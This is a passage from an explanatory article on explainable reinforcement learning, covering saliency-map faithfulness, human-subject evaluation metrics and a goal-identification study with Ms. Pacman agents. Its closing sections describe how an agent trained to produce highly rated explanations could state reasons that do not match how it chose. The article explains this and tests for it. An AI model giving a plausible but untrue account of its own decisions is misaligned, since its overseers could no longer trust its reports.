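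Researchers have since mostly tried to improve the maps and measure their quality. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) introduces VisionMask, which learns to produce a separate map for each action, and reports that its maps were more faithful than those of five other methods across six environments. A faithful map highlights all the regions that substantially affect the output and no others. Researchers often check this by removing the highlighted regions and seeing whether the output changes. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which concerns medical images, the results depend on how large the removed regions are, what replaces them and which output researchers measure.

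Researchers have also compared agents' maps with human gaze. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes a study in which the two became more similar as the agents learned. However, a person's gaze and an agent's map can fall on the same enemy for different reasons.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue that the underlying problem is that researchers have no complex system with fully known workings on which to test explanation methods. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can calculate how small changes in its memory or program would affect each pixel. Both of their versions matched a standard emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now apply an explanation method to the console and compare the result with how it really works. So far, they have demonstrated this on only a few examples. The console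 is also not a trained network, so success there would not guarantee that a method works on an agent.

Even a perfectly faithful map would answer only part of the owner's question. It would show which parts of the current picture affected the left turn, but not what the agent expected to happen afterwards.

### Prediction, cause and satisfaction

An explanation can help people predict what the agent will do, correctly state the cause of its action, or leave them feeling that they understand. A complete printout of the network's calculations would state the cause, but people couldn't use it to predict the agent's actions. If the agent goes left out of habit, regardless of which room is better, the explanation "it wants the better room" could satisfy the agent's owner and help them predict its next hundred trips, but still be wrong about the cause.

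Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for not testing explanations on people, or for relying on participants' opinions when they do. They recommend asking participants to predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, or find a change in the situation that would make it act differently. The last task comes closest to testing whether participants know why the agent acted, because researchers can make the change and run the agent to check the answer.

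Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried the goal test on 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing lives quickly. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's decision and chose the agent's goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

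| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| A description and graph of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

The sentence stated the agent's next action but hardly helped participants identify the goal. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose lives, because it predicted negative rewards only for that agent. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from the ones networks use.

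Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Among those who read a description of the next action, more confident answers were correct less often. A company that tested its explanations only by asking customers whether they were clear would learn little about whether the explanations worked.

The experiment treats the reward an agent was trained on as the agent's goal. If training had produced a different tendency, as it did in the first CoinRun agent, a participant who correctly identified that tendency would be marked wrong.

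*ACTER* (2024) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants whose explanations suggested different actions the agent could have taken to avoid a failure were significantly more confident than those who saw only which actions had caused it, but they identified the correct action about as often (42.59% and 42.22% of cases). *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations, since people tend to like simple ones.

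*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a small user test of policy graphs, in which 20 participants answered questions about how several agents worked together. They did better with a new type of summary than with a separate policy graph for each agent, probably because they had to compare the graphs to work out who was cooperating. These graphs did not include intentions, so the result doesn't directly count against Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' method, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't assume people find a graph easy to use.

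### The agent's own account

Some agents can answer the owner's question in words. Suppose designers give the maze agent a second output that writes a sentence after each move, and train that output on explanations that people rate highly. An agent with a lookup table and an agent that searches could both learn to produce "I went left because the better room is there." The sentence would be true of the agent that searches, but it can't describe how the other agent chose, because the lookup table has no information about rooms.

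Using another model to write the explanation adds a source of error. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a decision tree to imitate an agent, then uses the tree to help a language model explain the agent's behaviour. In a simulated rescue task, the trees' accuracy ranged from 82.94% to 100%, depending on the agent and its behaviour. When a tree and the agent disagree, even a clear and sensible explanation may describe a decision the agent did not make. Participants in the study answered separate questions about whether an explanation was reasonable, whether it was helpful and what it implied about the agent's next move.

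The owner can test an agent's account like any other explanation. If the agent goes left because the better room is there, it should go right when the picture of the maze shows that room empty. If it correctly reports that the room is empty but still goes left, the information affected what it said but not which door it chose, and its earlier explanation was probably wrong.
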